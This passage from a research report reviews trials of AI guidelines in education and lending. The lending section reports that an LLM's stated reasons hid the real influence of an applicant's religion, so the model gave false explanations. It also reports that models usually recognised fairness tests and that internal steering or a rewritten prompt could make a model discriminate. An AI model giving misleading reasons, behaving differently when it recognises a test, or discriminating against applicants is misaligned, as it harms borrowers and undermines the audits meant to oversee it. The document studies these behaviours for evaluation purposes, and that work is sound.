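| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with students who practiced without AI, students who used GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students who used GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam.

The 5-point gap between the two tutors' exam scores measures the effect of the safeguard, because both groups used the same AI. Without the GPT Base group, the study would have found only that GPT Tutor made no difference to exam results, and a school might have dismissed the hints as useless. The exam was also necessary, because both tutors would have looked excellent without it.

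The main results in Bastani and colleagues' paper compare each tutor with no AI rather than with the other tutor. Assuming the two estimates are independent, the published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 10 points for the 5-point gap between the tutors. The safeguard probably prevented harm, but how much is uncertain. There is no sign that GPT Tutor taught students more than textbooks did, since the interval for that comparison is about 3 points worse to 2 points better.

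GPT Tutor's instructions also differed from GPT Base's by including the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, which teachers had supplied. This could matter a lot, because GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. GPT Tutor may therefore have helped by avoiding false answers, by withholding answers, or both.

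Bastani and colleagues think that copying caused most of the harm. Students most often asked GPT Base for the answer. Its logical errors lowered their practice scores but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam questions, as you would expect if students copied the answers without taking them in. This is reasonable evidence, but a better test would be a factorial trial that added a chatbot that gives answers from the teachers' solutions and one that gives hints without them. The result would matter to schools because writing solutions and listing likely mistakes for every problem takes teachers' time, and newer models make far fewer errors in school maths than GPT-4 did.

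Students misjudged how the AI tools affected their exam performance. Those with GPT Base did worse in the exam but didn't think they had, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better when they hadn't. A school that used a student survey to evaluate either tool would have reached the wrong conclusion about its effect.

Students took the exam straight after the practice, so the trial can't show what they remembered a month later or how a whole year with either tutor would affect them. The trial took place in one school, where about three-quarters of the students in the main sample had two parents with degrees and more than 60% had private tutoring. Practice scores counted towards final grades, which gave students a reason to copy.

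The trial differed most from ordinary life in its supervision. A teacher and another staff member watched every session to keep students off other websites, whereas a student doing homework with GPT Tutor could open ChatGPT in another tab. The trial shows what a hints-only tutor does when students have no alternative, and a school that wants to set one for homework would need a separate test.

### Explanations, answers and other rules

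Most research on AI in education can't show whether a guideline works. For Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on 1,686 papers relevant to schools, and only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Among the 868 newest papers, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments (comparisons without random assignment), but only 32 met the standard. An LLM did the first round of screening and may have wrongly rejected some papers.

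The 52 studies are a better guide than the field's many positive summaries. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports an audit of 39 studies that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, but the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI tends to help more when people use it to understand material than when they use it to get work done, although neither use reliably improves learning. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, for Education Week, that almost all the promising uses came with caveats.

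One study behind this conclusion gave 211 US undergraduates either AI or traditional resources to learn an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. Those with AI knew more, both immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who mainly asked the AI for explanations retained more of their gains than those who mainly had it draft text. But students chose how to use the AI, so the difference may be because those who asked for explanations were keener to learn.

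Other trials that Walker and colleagues summarise varied the rule itself while giving both groups an LLM:

| Rule or safeguard | Participants | Result compared with AI without it |
|---|---|---|
| Give encouragement and hints before the answer | 199 US college students | Lower test scores |
| Wait ten minutes before using the chatbot | 334 university students in Germany | Worse performance |
| Write your own debugging hint before seeing the AI's | 97 US graduate students | No significant difference in learning |
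| Use prompts about learning strategies or the value of the material | 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 | No significant difference in knowledge |
| Let software decide when the chatbot is available | 105 university students in Spain | Higher reading scores, but no better than without AI |
| Show the reasoning step by step, not just the solution | 122 high-school students in Belgium and Spain | Better performance |

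The trial in the top row makes it harder to treat the Turkish result as a general rule. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao et al., 2026) tested GPT-5 feedback on exercises about combining words and pictures in teaching. One group of students got the correct answer with an explanation straight away, while the other got encouragement and hints first. The students given hints first reported more mental effort and felt more independent, but they learned less.

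The two trials differ in many ways, including the subject, the age of the students and the quality of the hints, which teachers helped write for the Turkish trial. Timing may also explain part of the contrast. Cao's students saw feedback only after submitting an answer, while the Turkish students could ask GPT Base before trying anything. Perhaps trying first matters more than the content of the AI's feedback. But the trial with 97 graduate students does not support this idea, and nobody has tested it on schoolchildren doing maths.

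In a larger trial in Tennessee, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*) randomly assigned more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 to practise maths on a learning platform with or without an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. Separately, they assigned half the students to a "mastery" rule, which required three correct answers in a row before the next exercise. About a week later, students took a short test on topics they had practised and topics they hadn't.

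Among students without AI, the rule raised the share who answered three questions in a row correctly on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, and the number of questions completed by 4.6. It did not improve their results a week later. The streak was an intermediate outcome, and a school that tracked only the platform's "mastery" figures would have wrongly considered the rule a great success.

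Among students under the mastery rule, those with the AI scored about three percentage points higher than those without it on the test question that matched the first exercise. Walker and colleagues call a gain from this trial significant, while Oreopoulos and colleagues call it only marginally significant. Among students with the AI, the estimated benefit of the rule was about 0.04 of a question out of two, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

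### AI help for tutors and teachers

An alternative to restricting what students see is to put an adult between them and the AI. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors during online maths sessions. Tutors can edit a suggestion, ignore it or ask for another. According to *LLM Support for Tutors*, 874 tutors and 1,787 US students in grades 3 to 8 took part over two months. Students whose tutors had the tool passed 66% of the short tests at the end of lessons, compared with 62% for the other students, but they did not score significantly higher in end-of-year exams.

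The benefit was largest among students of less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Oreopoulos and colleagues note that tutors with the AI tool asked more guiding questions and were less likely to give away the answer. The tool therefore seems to have spread a good teaching habit, but the trial can't isolate the value of human review because it compared tutors with and without the tool.

Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial by Google and the education company Eedi that used a stricter guideline. A human tutor had to review each message from LearnLM, Google's teaching model, before a student saw it. The 165 UK students did at least as well with this arrangement as with human tutors alone. Because tutors checked every message, the trial can't show how unchecked messages would have affected students. The obvious next trial would have tutors check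 every message for half the students and only a sample for the rest.

Results look worse when teachers get a general-purpose assistant and little guidance. In a trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in Turkey, Sungu and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of teachers a GPT-4o chatbot for lesson planning, assessment and other work. Average exam scores didn't change, but students' motivation and confidence fell, even though nobody told them their teachers were using AI. Scores fell among students of the lower-performing teachers, whereas Tutor CoPilot had helped lower-performing tutors most.

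Walker and colleagues reported that teachers mostly used the chatbot to generate materials and accepted them with minimal revision. This resembles the over-reliance seen among clinicians and suggests a guideline worth testing: "Before using AI-written material, the teacher must adapt it to the class and work through every question." A trial would give two groups of teachers the chatbot but give only one group the rule, then compare the teachers' edits and their students' exam scores and motivation.

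### Rules on declaring AI use

Many schools and universities tell students to declare any AI they use in their work. None of the 52 studies in the Stanford review varied this requirement, so they can't show whether it makes students more honest or affects what they learn.

Compliance with a rule that students must declare AI use is hard to measure because students who break it have a reason to hide it. Counting declarations doesn't help, since a low count could mean that few students used AI or that few admitted it. Surveys give some idea of how many students use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, cites a 2025 national survey in which 54% of US middle and high school students said they had used AI for school. If only 5% of a school's students declared using AI, the school would have good reason to suspect that some were breaking the rule, though much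 of the use reported in the survey may have been for revision or other work that needed no declaration.

A technique called randomised response makes it safer to be honest. Each student privately rolls a die before answering the question "Did you use AI on this essay without declaring it?" Anyone who rolls a 1 ticks "yes" and anyone who rolls a 6 ticks "no", whatever the truth. Everyone else answers truthfully. A "yes" no longer incriminates anybody, but the school can still work out the overall rate:

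share who tick "yes" = 1/6 + 4/6 × true share

If 40% of 300 students tick "yes", the true share is (0.40 − 0.167)/0.667, or about 35%. If another 20% declared their use, then 55% used AI, and only 36% of those users (20/55) obeyed the rule. The die makes the estimate less precise, with a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, compared with 5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

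Researchers can also look for signs of hidden chatbot use. Rismanchian and colleagues, in a working paper covered by the Stanford review, analysed 3.2 million interactions with the maths platform ALEKS from before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared text problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. After the release, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised. When supervised, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise get 70% right would get about 64%.

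In FutureEd's *From the Field*, Rismanchian worries that the same "cognitive surrender" may be happening in writing and science. The method is clever because it doesn't rely on students admitting they used AI, but it can't identify which students did, and another change may have affected text problems around the same time. It will also become less useful as more students give photos of graphs to models that can read images.

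A trial of a declaration rule could give every class in a course the same permission to use AI and require a randomly chosen half to declare it. Since only those classes would have to declare, the groups should be compared on measures that apply to both, such as total AI use, estimated with the die, and scores on a supervised test. In the declaring classes, the trial could also measure what share of AI users declared their use. Markers shouldn't see the declarations, because students could then get lower marks for being honest.

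### Privacy and unequal access

Evidence on fairness is limited and mixed. In the Turkish trial, both tutors narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but this effect disappeared in the exam. Elsewhere, ChatGPT widened the gaps for programming students who started with little knowledge. An eight-week trial of 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone found that lessons built around Google's Gemini raised maths scores overall, but more for pupils who were already good at maths. In Taiwan, by contrast, software that adapted the order of Python exercises helped beginners and students at lower-tier schools most. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI reduces or increases inequality. A test of any guideline should report results by prior attainment as well as on average.

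There is even less evidence on privacy. Tutor CoPilot removed tutors' and students' names before sending conversations to GPT-4. This is a sensible safeguard, but the trial tested whether tutors' suggestions improve learning, so it can't show whether anyone could still have identified a child. The Stanford review groups its studies by academic and social-emotional outcomes and has no category for privacy.

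### The New York and Los Angeles restrictions

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts gave researchers an unusual opportunity. New York City announced a one-year pause on generative AI use by students up to grade 8 (about age 13 to 14). Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, reports that the pause affects about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the district's students. High-school students may still use AI in limited ways, for example to learn about AI or prepare for careers. Assistive technology remains available for disabled students and English learners.

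According to Taitt, in *No AI until high school*, teachers can still use approved AI tools to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages, but they cannot use them to grade work, monitor behaviour, counsel students in crisis or write special education plans. Days before term, Chalkbeat reported in *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) that it was still unclear which tools the ban covered.

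The Los Angeles school district has restricted generative AI for students of every age. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that software now blocks all generative AI tools on the district's student laptops and tablets. The restriction applies to the 2026–27 school year while the district writes new guidelines, according to *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students* (Sunil, 2026). *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (LAist, 9 October 2026) reports mixed reactions from experts and students.

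Neither district randomised anything, but New York's rule divides students by grade, which allows a difference-in-differences comparison. Researchers could compare the change in grade 8, which the ban covers, with the change in grade 9, which it doesn't. Here are some invented results from a supervised test without AI:

| Average score | Spring 2026 | Spring 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York grade 8 (banned) | 60.0 | 62.0 | +2.0 |
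| New York grade 9 (limited use) | 63.0 | 64.0 | +1.0 |
| Similar districts without a ban, grade 8 | 61.0 | 62.0 | +1.0 |
| Similar districts without a ban, grade 9 | 64.0 | 64.5 | +0.5 |

In New York, grade 8 improved by 1 point more than grade 9. In districts without a ban, grade 8 also improved more than grade 9, by 0.5 points, perhaps because of an easier exam or a new textbook. Subtracting this from New York's 1 point leaves an estimated benefit of 0.5 points from the ban. If the city had decided beforehand that the ban was worthwhile only for a gain of at least 1 point, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 0.9, the ban would have failed.

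The test has to be supervised, because a ban on AI could lower homework marks even if students learn more. In Turkey, similarly, students without AI had the lowest practice scores.

Eighth-graders and high-school students take different state exams, so a 2-point gain on one isn't comparable with a 2-point gain on the other. The best solution is a common test that schools already gave in both grades before the ban. Without one, researchers can express each year's average relative to the spread of scores on the same exam in earlier years. Comparing the results with other districts in the state also helps because their students take the same exams, so a change in one exam's difficulty should affect both groups.

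Researchers should compare this year's eighth-graders with last year's rather than follow the same children into grade 9, because children who move up to high school change school, teachers and subjects at the same time as the rule changes. Grade 9 is also a good comparison group only in the first year, because the students who enter it in autumn 2027 will have just spent a year under the ban and may still be affected by it.

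**Home use.** Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that students can still open ChatGPT on their own devices. Suppose anonymous surveys show that the share of eighth-graders who use AI for schoolwork falls from 50% to 35%, with no change in grade 9. The ban would then have stopped only 15% of students from using it, and an average gain of 0.5 points across all students would imply an average gain of about 3.3 points (0.5/0.15) among those who stopped. This assumes that the ban affects scores only by stopping AI use. A survey that starts now would have no baseline, so researchers would have to ask students about last year or find a survey from before the ban.

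The assumption in that calculation doesn't hold in New York, which introduced screen-time limits at the same time. Middle-school students may now use individual devices for no more than 45 minutes a day, and students in grades 3 to 5 for no more than 30. If scores rise, the cause could be less AI or less time on laptops, so the results would only show the combined effect of the changes.

The Los Angeles moratorium covers every grade, so researchers would have to compare the district's students with those in the same grades in similar California districts. Both groups would take the same tests and nobody would be changing schools, but the comparison would work only if the districts would otherwise have followed similar trends. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) presents the moratorium as one of several moves to limit classroom technology, so here too the effect of AI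 may be hard to isolate.

The main statistical problem is that each policy covers just one district, so a new curriculum or a teachers' strike could move the whole district's scores. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of children makes the scores very precise but doesn't remove this problem. Researchers can check for it by running the same calculation on years and districts that had no ban. If half-point gaps turn up regularly, a half-point gap in 2027 is weak evidence that the ban had an effect. Researchers should also treat spring 2023 scores with care, because both districts had already blocked ChatGPT once. Los Angeles did so in December 2022 and New York in January 2023, and both had softened their restrictions by that August (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

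A test of a ban is also limited, because it can show whether students do better with less AI at school but not which rules would make AI safe to bring back. Both restrictions are temporary, and the districts could learn much more by lifting them in stages. A district could, with the consent that research on children requires, choose schools at random to regain access first and leave the rest under the ban for another term. Some of the chosen schools would get an ordinary chatbot and others a tutor that holds back answers. A supervised exam at the end of that term would repeat the Turkish comparison across dozens of schools, using current models and including homework.

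## Testing guidelines in finance

Ethical principles look easier to test in lending than in teaching or medical advice, because a bank knows whom it approved and which of those borrowers repaid. But definitions of fairness can conflict, so the bank has to choose which one to measure before it sees the results.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 80 would repay it, and in group B, 50 would. In both groups, a model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't.

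| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 45 |
| Approved but would not repay | 4 | 10 |
| Total approved | 76 | 55 |
| Repayment among those approved | 95% | 82% |

The model makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, so it meets the standard called equalised odds. But group B's approval rate is only 0.72 times group A's (55/76), so the model does badly on disparate impact. Approved borrowers in group B also repay less often than those in group A. Someone who looked only at repayment might conclude that the model favours group B, since it accepts riskier borrowers from that group.

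A short formula shows why this happens:

odds of repayment among those approved = odds of repayment in the whole group × (share of good applicants approved / share of bad applicants approved)

The part in brackets is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for both groups. In group A, the odds of repayment start at 80/20 = 4 and rise to 18, so 18 approved borrowers repay for each one who doesn't. In group B, the odds start at 1 and rise to 4.5. If the groups start with different odds and the model approves any bad applicants, equal error rates must produce unequal repayment rates among approved borrowers.

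Equal approval could also do some borrowers lasting harm, because to approve 76 people in group B, the bank would have to lend to at least 16 more people who would default.

Real gaps in approval rates are hard to interpret because the groups may also differ in risk. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, cite figures showing that lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for a common type of US mortgage in 2023. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that differences in measurable risk, such as credit scores, explain most of the racial gaps in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. Risks that the researchers couldn't observe directly explain at least some of the remainder. Unequal treatment may therefore account for a small part of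 the raw gap. But credit scores can reflect past disadvantage, so a lender that treats applicants with equal scores equally satisfies only one idea of fairness.

### Paired loan applications

A paired test compares how a model treats two applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's race or sex. This avoids part of the problem because researchers don't need to know who would repay. But the test only shows whether the model treats otherwise identical applications equally, so a model could pass it while approving far fewer people from one group.

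Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

One LLM in a study of eight approved Black loan applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, about the same effect as taking 120 points off a white applicant's credit score. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. All eight LLMs suggested higher rates for Black applicants.

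A lender wouldn't normally tell the model an applicant's race. When Bowen and colleagues instead used names that most people perceive as Black or white, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and its interest gap to 0.10. These figures are a better guide to what might happen in practice, though even the smaller approval gap would affect many applicants at a large bank.

The study also repeated the original experiment, with race stated, but gave the model a guideline before each question: "You should use no bias in making this decision." The approval gap disappeared and the interest gap fell from 0.35 points to 0.14. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws reduced the gaps less, by about 70% for approval and 30% for interest. The experiment compares the same AI with and without a guideline, but it is only a conformity test because nobody received a loan. A line that states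 the applicant's race is also unusually easy for a model to ignore.

Conference slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), also titled *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, add that Black and white borrowers fell behind on their payments at similar rates, so higher risk does not seem to justify the higher interest. This part of the evidence is weak. Among 1,000 real loans, the rate was 1.1 percentage points higher for Black borrowers, with a standard error of 4.2. The true difference could be anywhere from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher, which is a wide range given that only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind.

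Studies of later models disagree about whether there is a gap and which group it favours. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Five models approved women slightly more often than men, and two favoured ethnic minorities. The gaps by sex, ethnicity and religion ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. Some models also favoured applications in formal or fluent English, which could disadvantage immigrants.

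The study counted only influences that a model seldom gave as a reason for its decision. In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, but its reasoning never cited religion. Instead, it treated the same level of debt as disqualifying in one reply and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A bank that copied such reasoning into a refusal letter would give the applicant a plausible but false explanation.

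The most recent models did better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). Five LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judged loan applications, job applications and medical triage cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for multiple tests.

The models nearly always recognised an obvious paired test, so Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some tests by asking models to rank four applicants of differing quality. When they asked the models directly what these requests were for, only 2% of the answers mentioned a fairness test. The disguised rankings showed no significant racial gap either, but for lending they were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier research on charitable aid. Each area also had only 12 basic applications, so the result may not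 hold for the variety of cases a bank sees.

A model can also pass a paired test and still be easy to push into discrimination. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with names associated with Black or white people. They found no racial gap in its approvals or confidence. But the model's internal calculations still distinguished the two sets of names, and artificially strengthening that signal could reverse almost all of the decisions. Another LLM could also rewrite the prompt to make the model discriminate without openly asking it to. Ordinary customers wouldn't trigger the internal change, so this doesn't show that the model would treat them unequally. But a bank has good reason to repeat its paired test whenever someone edits the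 prompt or retrains the model.

### When an instruction to be fair backfires

Agarwal and colleagues used a different sign of race, the applicant's neighbourhood, to test four small open models from 2024. They made 8,373 pairs from real applications that US lenders had refused. In each pair, one version kept the original neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and the other placed the same applicant in a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar average income in the same metropolitan area.

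Three of the models refused the first version clearly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions with a white neighbourhood.

The researchers then added one of three instructions: to be fair and obey the law, to ignore the neighbourhood, or to act as a fair-lending examiner. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but the examiner role raised it to 14.1. The instruction to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen 2.5's gap from 4.1 points to 6.8. No instruction reduced the gap for all four models.

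Refusal reasons differed too. Mistral refused the two versions about equally often, so a test of decisions alone would have made it look fair. But when it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the versions with a white neighbourhood. US rules require lenders to give specific reasons, and "Other" gives an applicant little to act on. Instructions to be fair made this disparity more common across the four models.

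These results probably overstate the problem for a real bank. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share and left out credit scores, so the models had little other information to use. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't use the message format the models had learnt in training, which may have weakened the instructions. Still, their results and the earlier success with GPT-4 Turbo show that the effect of telling a model to be fair depends on the model and the wording. A bank should test any such instruction with its own prompt and application form, and check the model's reasons as well as its decisions.

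### Whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI

Many oversight rules assume that a person who can overrule a discriminatory AI will do so. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

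The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or paid back more money.

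One group of professionals made decisions without AI. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

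Professionals did not follow the AI blindly. Even when it rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Their oversight weakened the AI's influence, but they didn't separate its useful advice from its discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. But those preferences affected choices about as much without AI as with it, so there is no sign that the AI made personal bias worse.

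The experiment is strong evidence that letting people overrule an AI, even with a warning, does not prevent discrimination. It can't show whether the warning helped, because everyone with the generic AI received it. Both AIs were also simple statistical models rather than LLMs. They graded applicants on a few characteristics, whereas an LLM's recommendation might come with a persuasive paragraph and no grades to inspect.

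In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Researchers could test such guidance in the same experiment. All participants would get the discriminatory AI, and a random half would also get a rule: "If an applicant leads only because of gender or nationality, ignore the AI's overall grade." The screen already showed a grade for each characteristic, so participants could apply the rule. The rule would fail if it reduced the gap between men and women with otherwise similar profiles by less than an amount set in advance.

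### Whether explanations help people spot mistakes

Transparency rules are often based on the assumption that people can challenge a bad decision if they know how the AI made it. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked them to imagine applying for credit in five cases. Participants saw the applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

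Chance decided which of four explanations each person saw:

- a data overview, which listed all the information available to the algorithm, its sources and the average for past applicants
- the main factors, which showed only the information that the algorithm considered and how much each item mattered
- a combination, which added sources and averages to the main factors
- the combination plus the exact rule behind the decision

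The table shows how many people judged each case correctly with the data overview, and the change in percentage points with each of the other explanations.

| Case | Data overview | Main factors | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal that relied too much on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
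| Refusal that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Showing people details of the algorithm's logic made them less likely to notice its flaws. In the case with a missing factor, the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000. About half of the people who saw the data overview challenged that refusal, compared with fewer than a third of those who saw the exact rule.

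Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether it made sense. The data overview may also have helped by putting the ignored income next to the average for other applicants. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

People preferred the explanations that helped them less. With the data overview, 62% thought they had enough information and 72% felt confident about challenging a wrong decision. With the other explanations, these figures were 74–78% and 76–78%.

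The best explanation depends on which mistakes the bank makes. Compared with the data overview, listing the main factors helped 2 more people in 100 spot false data, but 6 fewer spotted one kind of faulty logic and 11 fewer spotted the other. If the two kinds of faulty logic are equally common, listing the main factors helps more people spot mistakes overall only when more than about 81% of wrong refusals result from false data. A bank could estimate that share by auditing a sample of refusals before it designs the letter.

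The study has no group without an explanation, so it can't show that any of the four explanations is better than none. Three of the five decisions were wrong, and participants knew that the algorithm could make errors, which may have made them more alert than real applicants. The study's definition of faulty logic is also debatable. The applicant who was refused on the basis of one factor had an income of £180,000 but also a record of debt collection, so a cautious lender might defend the refusal. Finally, spotting a mistake is only an intermediate outcome, because the applicant still has to complain and the bank has to change its decision.

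### Reviewing documents with planted errors

*AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) describes a planned experiment, registered in January 2026, on staff who check AI-written documents. HR and finance managers will review drafts, such as job descriptions or budgets, that contain deliberate errors. Everyone in the same field will see the same drafts, but a random third will be told that an AI tool wrote them, a third that a human employee did, and the rest that the author was "ALEX-3, an AI employee". The researchers will then compare how many errors people find, how often they pass a problem to someone else and how confident they are when they sign off.

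The registration predates the results, but the design could show whether the label affects how many errors managers find, because the drafts are otherwise identical. If managers find fewer errors in the work of an "AI employee", a bank could improve its reviews just by changing what it calls the software.

The researchers expect about 260 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points with 80% power for a single error that half of reviewers normally catch. Counting errors across all five documents should allow them to detect smaller effects. The experiment doesn't compare review rules, but the same drafts could be used to do so. Half the managers could follow a rule to check every figure against its source, while the others review the drafts as they normally would.

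### AI financial advice

There is less evidence on financial advice from AI. Financial Institutions News (2025) summarises two FCA pilots with LLMs. One produced simpler definitions of financial terms for different reading ages, and the other compared LLM answers about cash savings with an ordinary FAQ page. The FCA's researchers saw strong potential to make information easier to read. They also concluded that checking the output requires both human judgement and automated tests, and that results depend on the context.

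Readable answers don't necessarily lead to good choices, since someone can understand a definition and still pick a poor savings account. In April 2026, a survey for the FCA asked UK consumers about their attitudes to AI in finance and how they use it, but self-reports also can't show whether AI advice leaves people better off.

Suppose a bank wants its chatbot to follow the guideline "Ask about expensive debts before recommending a savings product." It could randomly split customers into two groups and give both the same chatbot, with the guideline switched on for only one group. After six months, it would compare how much interest each group had paid on overdrafts and credit cards. The bank already has these figures for its own accounts, so it wouldn't have to rely on customers' memories, but it would miss debts held elsewhere.

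### Why live trials are rare

None of these experiments involved a bank's real decisions, probably in part because of confidentiality. Banks guard trade secrets, as AI companies do, but they also have to protect customers' data and keep the details of their lending models from fraudsters.

Liability also deters banks from testing, because a bank that finds unequal treatment in its own trial has created evidence that a customer or regulator could use against it. If it never runs the trial, less evidence exists, though customers may be no better off. Regulators' supervised testing schemes may ease this worry, but they can't solve the problem of missing data.

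A bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. In the example with two groups, it would see that 72 of the 76 approved borrowers in group A repaid, but not that 8 of the 24 rejected applicants would have. The bank can therefore calculate approval rates and repayment among borrowers, but not the error rates needed to test for equalised odds. The data on real loans that Bowen and colleagues used to compare missed payments has the same gap, because lenders had approved all of those loans.

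The direct solution is to lend to a random sample of rejected applicants, but this is expensive and may be cruel. To estimate within about 6 percentage points how many of group A's rejected applicants would repay, the bank would have to lend to about 240 of them, and about 160 would default. Lending only to people who just missed the cut-off would cause fewer defaults, but the bank would learn nothing about the rest. Credit records could show whether rejected applicants repaid another lender, though that loan may have been smaller or more expensive. Testing mortgage decisions would also take longer, since a borrower may pay for several years before getting into difficulty, and the bank may have replaced its model by then.

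### A trial of a refusal letter

A bank can avoid much of this difficulty by testing a guideline about explanations, because it can measure whether mistakes get corrected instead of whether loans get repaid. Suppose a bank uses an LLM to help assess personal loans and draft refusal letters, and wants to test this guideline: "Every refusal letter must list all the information the bank used or could have used, where it came from and how it compares with other applicants' information." Some refused applicants would get this letter, and the comparison group would get the bank's usual one. Both letters would state the main reason for the refusal and how to appeal.

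The bank would first check that the stated reasons are true. If a letter gives high debt as the reason, staff can lower the debt in a copy of the file and run the model again. If the model still rejects the application, debt was not the deciding factor, or not the only one. The bank should also test both letters online with planted mistakes. Belton and colleagues got their best result with a full list of data and no main reason, so adding the reason could undo some of the benefit.

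In the live trial, software would randomly choose which letter each refused applicant gets. The main measure would be the number of wrong refusals per 1,000 refusals that applicants get reversed within 60 days. Two senior underwriters would judge each appeal against the bank's lending policy without knowing which letter the applicant had received. The bank wouldn't need to find every wrong refusal, because random assignment should spread them about equally between the groups.

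If 10 in every 1,000 refused applicants now get a wrong refusal reversed, detecting a rise to 15 would take about 7,700 refused applicants in each group, at the 5% significance level with 80% power. Software assigns each applicant to a group separately, so the sample doesn't need to be larger to account for clustering. A large lender might have enough refused applicants within a few months.

Suppose the bank considers the new letter worthwhile only if it leads to at least 5 more reversals per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval would extend a little over 3 on either side of the estimate, so the letter would fail if the measured gain was below about 1.7, because the whole interval would then be below 5. The bank would also audit a sample of letters to check that the lists were complete, and count appeals without merit, which take up staff time and raise false hopes. It should report results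 separately for people who speak English as a second language, since a long list may help them less.

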